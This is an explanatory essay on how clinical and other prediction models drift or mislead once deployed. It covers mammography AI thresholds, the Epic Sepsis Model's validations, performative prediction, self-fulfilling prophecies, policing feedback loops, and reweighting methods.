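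The upgrade affected Mia through the image processing. An X-ray machine records a raw signal, and its workstation then reduces the noise, sharpens edges and adjusts the contrast to suit a human reader. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) explains that screening centres rarely keep the raw data for long, so companies design their AI to read the processed images. If an upgrade alters the processing, the AI receives different pixel values for the same breast. This is a covariate shift, because the input changes but whether the woman has cancer does not.

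Mackenzie and colleagues describe the change in sharpness as hardly visible to the human eye. (They say recalls rose about fourfold, but the Aberdeen researchers' own figure is about threefold.) The human first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it. That reader's sensitivity did not fall, so a radiologist asked whether the new software was safe would reasonably have said yes.

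An operator can easily miss such a change. The X-ray machine's manufacturer writes the upgrade, and the AI's supplier may not be involved. Mackenzie and colleagues found that manufacturers' notes on what has changed are sometimes incomplete. The image headers record the software version and the processing settings, but each manufacturer stores the settings in a different place, often as an unexplained string of letters and numbers. Hospitals also cannot always undo an upgrade that turns out badly.

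Machines don't all get software upgrades at the same time. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography machines of seven models, and found between two and seven software versions in use on each model within about a year. They also followed 26 machines tested by a single department from 2011 to 2024, which between them were running two to six versions at any one time. A national screening programme that used one AI threshold for every machine would therefore apply it to many kinds of picture.

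Kheiron dealt with the problem in Aberdeen by setting a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. On the examinations not used to set the thresholds, Mia's recall rate fell from 48.3% at the original threshold to 13.0%. Mia still found 277 of the 303 cancers, 21 fewer than at the original threshold but 16 more than the first human reader, who recalled 5.4% of the women. Before it could set the new thresholds, Kheiron needed more data from the upgraded machines, including another 35 confirmed cancers from one of them.

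Mia was not in use, so it has no detection lag to report. A working service could have detected a jump of this size within a month by counting recalls, long before anyone knew which of the women had cancer. In the month with the lowest recall rate after the upgrade, Mia recalled 79 of 332 women on one machine. The old rate, at most 13%, would have produced about 43 recalls, give or take 6.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, which the researchers caught in about two weeks. In 2023 they ran Google's mammography AI at 12 screening sites in London without letting it influence any decision. They had chosen its threshold using images from 2016. In the first results, the AI recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3%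 for the first human readers. They raised the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

The AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so the AI was still ranking the women well and only the threshold was out of date. The human readers' rates were a helpful comparison, because a fortnight of unusually difficult cases would probably have raised their rates as well as the AI's. But Kelly and colleagues warn that the rates varied a lot from week to week, which would make a smaller shift hard to see.

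### A sepsis score that disappointed from the start

The Epic Sepsis Model has scored far more patients than either of the other two. Epic Systems sells medical-records software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic released the first version in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the software alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* gives 5 or 6 as a typical threshold.

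Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

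Correct alerts often added little because doctors had already given many of those patients antibiotics promptly. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, 7% of all sepsis cases.

Much of the gap between about 0.8 and 0.63 comes from how the two sides measured, rather than from decay. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that hospitals bill inconsistently and that clinicians miss some sepsis. His team used a definition closer to those of the CDC and Medicare, and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that the two sides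 differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

### The alerts of April 2020

The pandemic then changed both the patients and the alerts. Between three and four weeks after the University of Michigan's first COVID-19 admission, the hospital paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' impression against records from Michigan and three other health systems.

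| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right about the numbers. Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. A monitoring system that counted only alerts would have reacted late. In the first week after the first case, the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise, but the total number of alerts was slightly lower than before because the hospitals were emptying.

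A change in the mix of patients can explain part of the rise in that share without any fault in the model. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who stayed away were healthier than those who remained. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%. The emptier wards can therefore explain at most 5 percentage points of the rise, which was roughly 11 points. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, from a model that responded badly to COVID-19, or from both.

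Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure the model's accuracy, so we don't know whether the extra alerts were correct. More than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified. Even correct alerts might have been of little use, since many hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections.

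There was good reason to suspect the model too. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* explains that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever in hospital patients had suggested a bacterial infection, but now it was often a symptom of the coronavirus. This concept drift coincided with a change in the mix of patients. Flu Trends had the opposite problem in 2009, because its inputs gave too weak a signal of a new disease.

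Michigan paused the alerts because they were disrupting work when nurses had little attention to spare, which was reason enough whether or not anyone knew the cause. The pause also came quickly compared with the 18 months for Flu Trends. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) observes that the clinicians who use such systems are generally responsible for spotting and reporting problems, and in this case they did so within a month.

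The nurses noticed a change, but the model had already been missing two thirds of sepsis cases in 2018 and 2019, which produced no sudden difference for anyone to report. A patient who develops sepsis without an alert looks like any other patient with sepsis, and staff who have only ever used a system in which one alert in eight is useful may think that is normal. Finding this older and probably larger problem required a retrospective study that applied a definition of sepsis to tens of thousands of records.

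### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

A later paper, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggests why the first version could look accurate in tests and still help so little. It examines the model's scores for 77,000 adults at Michigan and what information each score could have been based on at the time.

Suppose a doctor becomes worried about a patient at two o'clock and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, which are entered in the medical record. At a quarter past two the model recalculates the patient's score, and the antibiotic order pushes it above the alert threshold. At five o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test that compares the alert with the criteria will count this as a success with almost three hours' warning, even though the doctor learned nothing from the alert.

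Kamran and colleagues therefore discarded the later scores in stages. Using only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, they found an AUROC of 0.62. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* gives 0.53 for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. For scores from before clinicians had recognised the sepsis, the AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published evidence that it benefited patients.

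Both could be true, if a reminder prompts staff to act on a suspicion they already have. But the finding makes it hard to believe that the model gave much early warning at Michigan. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) also says that the data that best identify sepsis can enter the record too late to help anyone treat it sooner.

Two county emergency departments in Houston had similar results after switching on the first version of the Epic sepsis model in December 2022. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) analysed the whole of 2023. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes. When only sepsis within six hours of an alert was counted, the model's sensitivity was 14.7% and its precision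 was 7.6%.

This was the model's first full year in Houston, so it had had little time to decay there. It was at least four years old by then, however, and may have decayed before it arrived. Ostermayer and colleagues give other possible reasons. Most of their patients were Hispanic or Black and many were poor, so they probably differed from the patients Epic built the model on. Epic had also defined sepsis differently than they did. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

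### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different method, an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals belonging to 95 organisations, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had adapted it to local data. To compare its performance fairly across the four, they chose a threshold for each health system that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

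| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Precision at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version is clearly better. The old one was still running in the background, and on the same patients it had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7 to 14%. The new version also depends much less on the doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. (The alerts were live during the study and could have influenced when doctors ordered tests, so these figures may be somewhat flattering.)

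Even at its best precision, 26%, the model still raises about three false alarms for every true one. To find one patient who will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

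The thresholds differ even more than the AUROCs. A threshold of 14 was enough to catch 60% of cases at Michigan. Michigan would have missed more cases with MetroHealth's threshold of 35, and MetroHealth would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's, even with no change in the model or in either hospital's patients.

### Decay, or a poor fit from the beginning?

When MetroHealth and Michigan began to use the same product, they measured AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.82 respectively. That gap is larger than the drop in any of Kopanitsa's systems over two years. A hospital that installs a model with a published AUROC of 0.92 and later measures 0.82 might well conclude that the model has decayed, even though the gap could have been there from the start.

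Write A_dev for the developer's figure, A₀ for the model's performance at the hospital when it goes into use, and Aₜ for its performance there at a later time t. The shortfall that the hospital sees can then be split in two:

A_dev − Aₜ = (A_dev − A₀) + (A₀ − Aₜ)

The first bracket is the local gap, which includes both a poor fit to the hospital's patients and any difference in how the developer and the hospital measure. The second bracket is decay. A hospital that knows only A_dev and Aₜ needs A₀, a local baseline, to separate the two, because it has one equation with two unknowns.

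The Michigan hospital stays that Wong, Otles and colleagues analysed ended in October 2019, before the pandemic began, so COVID-19 cannot explain the model's AUROC of 0.63. If the first local test had used records from the summer of 2020, almost everyone would have blamed the pandemic. Digital Health Insights still connects the 2018 and 2019 results with the pandemic and presents them as an example of dataset shift.

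Later figures also count against decay as the main explanation. In the 2026 study, the first version's AUROC was at least 0.65 at all four health systems, including Michigan, so it did no worse there in the winter of 2024–25 than it had six years earlier. The comparison is rough, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the later one included emergency patients who soon went home, most of whom are easy to rank as low-risk. Those differences could hide a modest decline. But the large gap was there from the first measurement, and the most plausible explanation is that the first version never worked well at Michigan.

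If a model used to work, the hospital can look for what changed and then repair a data feed, move a threshold or retrain. A model that never worked has no earlier state to restore, so the hospital has to adapt it to its own patients or do without it. An alarm that detects change will also never go off for a model that performs equally badly every week.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a proper baseline at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston. The researchers trained the second version of the model on about 250,000 of the group's own visits from early 2023. From March to August 2024, they ran it and stored its scores every 15 minutes without showing them to anyone, so its alerts could not change the outcomes. They then compared the scores with the outcomes of 198,494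 visits and found no drift in the weekly AUROC.

The result depended heavily on the definition of sepsis. For the same model and patients, the AUROC was 0.94 with criteria based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 with the definition researchers use most often, and 0.85 with the CDC's. A hospital that switched from Medicare's definition to the CDC's between two tests would see the AUROC fall by 0.09 and might look for a fault that did not exist.

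How researchers count the predictions matters even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals, also near Boston. They first took one score per stay, as most studies do. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for the others, the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then assessed the scores hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

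The hourly figures are probably closer to what a nurse experiences, although they depend on the choice of an eight-hour window. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated a common remedy for too many alerts, silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped further to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence the later alert that mattered. A hospital that silences alerts would therefore need a baseline measured with silencing.

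Even a careful baseline is incomplete. The silent run at Mass General Brigham covered only spring and summer, so it did not measure how the model performs in a flu season, and a dip in its first winter might be an ordinary seasonal pattern. Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure performance precisely. The group's two smallest had only 31 cases of sepsis between them under the CDC's definition, and the 95% confidence interval for their AUROC ran from 0.82 to 0.94. With an interval that wide, operators could easily miss a later fall of 0.05, which is as large as the one Kopanitsa found in a sepsis model over two years.

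## What happens when a model changes the data it is judged by?

Mass General Brigham could get a clean baseline for its sepsis model because nobody saw the scores during the silent run. Once staff see a model's predictions and act on them, they change some of the outcomes the hospital will later use to check the model.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would fall seriously ill without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the illnesses, so 20 patients fall ill. The model's measured precision drops from 40% to 20%, although it flagged the right patients and 20 of them benefited. If 10 patients it did not flag also fall ill, its measured sensitivity, the share of cases it caught, drops from 80% (40 of 50) to 67% (20 of 30).

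Retraining on these records would harm patients. The records show that one in five such patients falls ill, but unless someone has recorded why staff gave the treatment, they don't show that the risk would have been twice as high without it. The retrained model therefore predicts a risk of 20%. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, staff stop treating this group, and the next year 40 of them fall ill. A model retrained on that year's records predicts 40% again, and treatment resumes. The hospital would alternate between good and bad years, and the model's predictions for this group would be wrong every year.

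In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out that the models that prompt the most successful treatment may have the lowest measured accuracy. In their example, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

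### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its standard mathematical form. It defines a performative prediction as one that influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write θ for the numbers inside a model, z for a case (its inputs and its label), and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on that case. Ordinary training assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of cases that arises when model θ is in use. The model's average loss in use is its performative risk:

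PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both its predictions and the cases on which they are tested. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

These can be different models, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose that 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank forecast a 50% risk for them, and that every percentage point added to the forecast raises the true rate by 0.2 points because the bank charges more interest. If the bank forecasts 70%, 74% default. If it then retrains and forecasts 74%, 74.8% default. After a few more rounds, the forecast and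 the default rate meet at 75%, which is the stable point.

The optimal forecast is 83.3%, and when the bank issues it, 76.7% of the borrowers default. This forecast is too high, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point. The bank gains accuracy by pushing more people into default, because outcomes become easier to predict as the default rate approaches 100%. The forecast is optimal only for the forecaster's loss, and a bank that cared about its borrowers would have to include their interests in the loss function.

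Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with a number ε:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

W is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. A small ε means that similar models produce similar data. Two further numbers describe the loss function. β limits how fast its slope can change, and γ is its minimum curvature, which is larger when the best model stands out more clearly from its neighbours. Repeated retraining is certain to settle on a single stable model if

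ε < γ / β

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time, from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

If the data respond too strongly or abruptly to the model, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case where the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The hospital with the 30% threshold has the same problem, because a small change in predicted risk can switch treatment on or off for a whole group.

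A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. The stable and optimal models lie close together when the response is weak and the loss function has enough curvature. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that they can be far apart in general, and proposes methods that minimise performative risk directly. The theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. Hospitals and banks change for many other reasons, so an operator who sees the data change after an update can't assume the model caused it.

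### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A harmful model can also look accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But they are the patients radiotherapy helped, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

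With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the result might look like this:

| Policy | Survivors among 100 with slow-growing tumours | Survivors among 100 with fast-growing tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once people act on it. In their simulations, the AUROC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

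A change in AUROC therefore means little without knowing whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination for a simple setting:

| Whom the hospital treated before | Whom it treats with the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
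| No one | Low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The table works because only one group's treatment changes in each row, so a wider gap between the groups must come from a change in that group. It assumes that the model divides patients into just two groups and that the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for looking back at models that hospitals deployed without a proper trial.

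A calibration check would have revealed a change at the cancer centre, where the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But calibration would also have changed at the hospital where treatment halved the number of illnesses. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or if the treatment had no effect on the patients for whom it changed.

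This casts some doubt on whether Kopanitsa's four hospital systems really declined. If doctors successfully treated the patients with the highest predicted risks, those predictions would look too extreme, and the calibration slope would drop below 1, as it did. But the slopes kept falling over two years, and for treatment to explain that, doctors would have had to act on the predictions increasingly often or effectively. The falling slopes were also linked to missing inputs, which suggests a fault in the data. Both causes may have contributed, and a calibration slope alone can't separate them.

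Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a model's beneficial effect on patients might also help explain low figures such as the Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan. That effect seems unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the model identified few patients whom doctors had not already treated promptly.

Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hospital that uses a model to decide who may receive ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs. The hospital does not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient is refused ECMO and dies. When the model is next trained, the records contain no such patients who received ECMO, and the predicted survival drops to 0%. ECMO may have improved in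 the meantime, but the hospital would not find out because it no longer tries ECMO on these patients.

### Simulations of hospital models

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how much damage retraining does when a model's warnings work. They used records of 130,000 intensive-care patients from Mount Sinai in New York and MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital.

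In their first simulation, they divided the Boston records into ten periods of equal length and trained a model to predict death. To simulate the hospital using the model in the next period, they changed the label from "died" to "survived" for a share of the patients whose deaths it had correctly predicted. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process, resetting the threshold after each update so that the model would catch 90% of deaths.

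Even when the warnings saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. For every 100 patients who survived, the retrained model raised 73 false alarms, up from 56. The losses levelled off after two or three rounds. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 without any intervention, 0.48 when the warnings saved 5% and 0.41 when they saved half. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that specificity fell by 9 to 39% in the published version. These are relative losses, and the 39% matches the fall from 0.44 to 0.27.

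A second assumption may partly explain why so few saved lives harm the model so much. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that staff would neglect some patients the model rated safe, so they changed 1% of the survivors in that group to deaths. If about one patient in ten dies, then among 1,000 patients the warnings save four or five, while neglect kills four or five others. The neglected patients looked healthy, so a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to flag many more healthy-looking people. They say that retraining impairs the model even without neglect, but their main figures combine the effects of saved lives and neglect.

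Their second simulation tested whether using one model can spoil the data used to train another. In the simulation, a model at Mount Sinai predicted kidney injury, and preventing the injury also prevented some deaths. The researchers then used the resulting records to train a new model to predict death.

| Share of correct kidney warnings that prevented the injury | Deaths removed from the training data (of 1,074) | AUPRC of the new model | Specificity of the new model |
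|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 18 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 185 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

(The AUPRC summarises precision and sensitivity over all thresholds.) The AUROC fell by 0.03 at most, from 0.86 to 0.83.

In a third simulation, both models ran at once. When staff acted on one model's prediction, they changed the patient's condition, so Vaid and colleagues counted the other model's prediction as invalid from then on. When staff acted on three quarters of the correct warnings, between a quarter and a third of each model's 23,053 predictions became invalid. This result depends heavily on the counting rule, because a prediction of death may still be useful after a patient has begun treatment for a kidney problem. Vaid and colleagues propose issuing every relevant prediction again after each change in care.

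Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated self-fulfilling predictions using 31,269 stays from an early version of the same Boston database. In the simulation, if the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the doctor believed it, the patient received palliative care instead of treatment and died. The false alarm then entered the records as a correct prediction.

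The researchers started with a false positive rate of 20% and retrained the model repeatedly, resetting the threshold each time to restore that rate. On patients whose labels the feedback loop had not affected, the false positive rate still rose, while the AUROC stayed level. The model still ranked patients properly, but the researchers were setting its threshold using false labels. In a chronological test, a model trained on the first two years of data and never updated performed better than one retrained every year within the loop. Without the loop, the model retrained every year performed much better than the one never updated.

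The rise was slower when doctors followed only some of the predictions. Retraining on just the most recent year of data was among the worst choices here because it discarded the older, clean labels, though the same approach helps a model adapt when its surroundings change.

Adam and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation is a worst case, because its doctors withhold treatment whenever they accept a prediction of death. Vaid and colleagues criticise earlier research for assuming that doctors would neglect patients to an unrealistic degree and rigidly follow wrong predictions. Both studies simulate the doctors' response, so they can show that a loop is possible but not how common or severe it is in working hospitals.

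Most evidence for retraining leaves out the model's effect on its own data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found that retraining every six months raised a model's average AUROC over six years from 0.875 to 0.893. But the simulation replayed old records, so the model's predictions could not affect admissions. The malware tests in which monthly retraining recovered so much accuracy have the same limitation. Retraining may well help in both cases, but these tests can't measure the harm it could do when a model's predictions alter the data it is retrained on.

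### Patrols and crime records

In predictive policing, software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers record crimes where they patrol but don't see crimes in the places they don't visit, and their records become the data for the next suggestion.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) represents the feedback between patrols and crime records with a Pólya urn, a probability model. In a simple version, an urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in district A and a blue ball for every recorded crime in district B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching district, and put the ball back. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes a patrol of that district more likely the next day. According to Adam and colleagues, Ensign and colleagues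 showed that even a slight difference in crime rates eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime.

The mathematics behind this is short. Let a and b be the numbers of red and blue balls, and λ_A and λ_B the chances that a patrol discovers a crime in each district. District A gains balls at a rate proportional to λ_A · a, and B at a rate proportional to λ_B · b. Leaving chance aside, the two records therefore grow together as

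a / a₀ = (b / b₀)^(λ_A / λ_B)

where a₀ and b₀ are the starting numbers. The patrols double-count the difference between the districts, because A gets more patrols and each patrol there also finds more crime.

Suppose both districts start with 100 recorded crimes, and A has twice as much crime as B. When B's record reaches 1,000, A's has reached 10,000, and A receives 91% of the patrols, although it has only 67% of the crime. If A has just 10% more crime, patrols shift towards it far more slowly. When B's record reaches 1,000, A's is about 1,260, and A receives 56% of the patrols with 52% of the crime. "Eventually" could mean a very long time, during which the police would probably change their software, boundaries or priorities.

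Even two identical districts may get unequal numbers of patrols. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final division of patrols is equally likely, from nearly all in A to nearly all in B. A few chance discoveries in the first weeks can determine which division results.

The runaway result depends on using only crimes that patrols discover. Reports from victims can add to B's record even when no officer is there. This would slow the loop, though people in some districts may be less willing to call the police. Patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues note. In that case a patrolled district would produce fewer records, and the software would send officers elsewhere, much as the hospital's model stopped flagging patients whom treatment had protected. Neither the urn model nor police records are enough to determine which way the loop runs in a real city. That would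 require a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims.

### Recommendations and machine-written data

Recommender systems have a similar problem. A music service learns which songs people like from what they play, but people mostly play what it offers them. A song it never recommends gets few plays, which looks like a lack of interest. Recommendations can also change people's tastes, so a later model may predict those tastes well partly because an earlier model shaped them.

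Models that write text or label pictures can end up learning from their own output when developers collect new training data from the internet. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examines this in image classification, labelling people's roles in pictures, and language modelling. Retraining on such data can make a model both more useful and more biased. The paper derives an upper limit on how much bias can grow in models that stay consistently calibrated. In its experiments, models were often more stable when they behaved as though they were sampling from the possible answers.

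Sampling can keep a model from amplifying an imbalance in its training data. Suppose 60% of the cooks in a set of pictures are women, and a model has to label blurred pictures in which nobody can tell the cook's gender. If it always gives the likelier answer, it labels every blurred cook a woman. A new training set made up half of the old set and half of the model's labels then contains 80% women, and repeating the process gives 90% and then 95%. If the model instead samples its answers, labeling 60% of the blurred cooks as women, the share stays at 60%.

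Fresh human data also limit the damage. Suppose half of every new training set comes from people, who still give the likelier answer 60% of the time. A model that always gives that answer then raises its share of the training set to 80%, where it stays. According to ACP Internist, an editorial published with Vaid and colleagues' study warned that large language models collapse when developers train them recursively on their own output. The calculation suggests that the danger depends a good deal on how much human data goes into each round and on how the model chooses its answers.

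### How to measure a model that people act on

Most remedies require a record of which predictions staff saw and acted on. Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to start keeping one immediately, because once an altered outcome is in a patient's record, nobody can later tell it from an ordinary one. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* repeats the recommendation and says it applies outside healthcare too. But Vaid and colleagues think hospitals would have to stop using their models until they had software to keep such records, and doctors would have to say whether a prediction had influenced them, which they may not always know.

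The most direct way to learn what would have happened without treatment is to leave a random group of flagged patients untreated. In the example at the start of this section, 40% of that group would fall ill, which would show that the model was still right. But to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points, the hospital would need to leave about 92 patients untreated, and about 18 of them would fall ill when treatment would have kept them well. No hospital could justify that for a treatment it knows works, but it might be able to if nobody knows whether the treatment helps, or if there isn't enough of it for everyone.

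Adam and colleagues doubt that doctors would accept randomness in the predictions, since two similar patients might get different results. A more acceptable design is the cluster-randomised trial, which van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues favour. Researchers give the model to randomly chosen wards or hospitals and compare their patients' outcomes with those in the remaining ones. The trial measures whether the model improves on ordinary care, but not what patients' risk would be without any treatment, because patients without the model still receive ordinary care. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

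Outside medicine, an unfiltered group is often easier to obtain. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes AI agents that screen credit cases in batches of 500. An analyst reviews every case the system flags but only 5% of those it clears, so nearly all false alarms are found and most misses are not. An automatic process that corrects the system using only the errors people find will tend to make the system flag fewer and fewer cases. Checking a random sample of the cleared cases harms nobody and takes only the analyst's time. But the analyst can learn little from a 5% sample in a single batch. If a batch contains nine misses, there is a 63% chance that the analyst will find none of them.

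Reweighting uses patients whom staff happened not to treat in place of a deliberately untreated group. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 50 are severe cases with a 60% risk of illness if untreated and 50 are mild cases with a 20% risk. Without treatment, 40 would fall ill. Doctors treat 45 of the severe cases and 25 of the mild ones. Of the 30 untreated patients, 3 severe and 5 mild cases fall ill, a rate of only 27%, because most of the untreated patients are mild cases. Inverse probability weighting corrects this by counting each untreated patient in inverse proportion to the chance that a similar patient goes untreated. One in ten severe cases went untreated, so each of those counts ten times. Half of the mild cases went untreated, so each of those counts twice. This gives 3 × 10 + 5 × 2 = 40 illnesses per 100 patients, the same number as if nobody had been treated.

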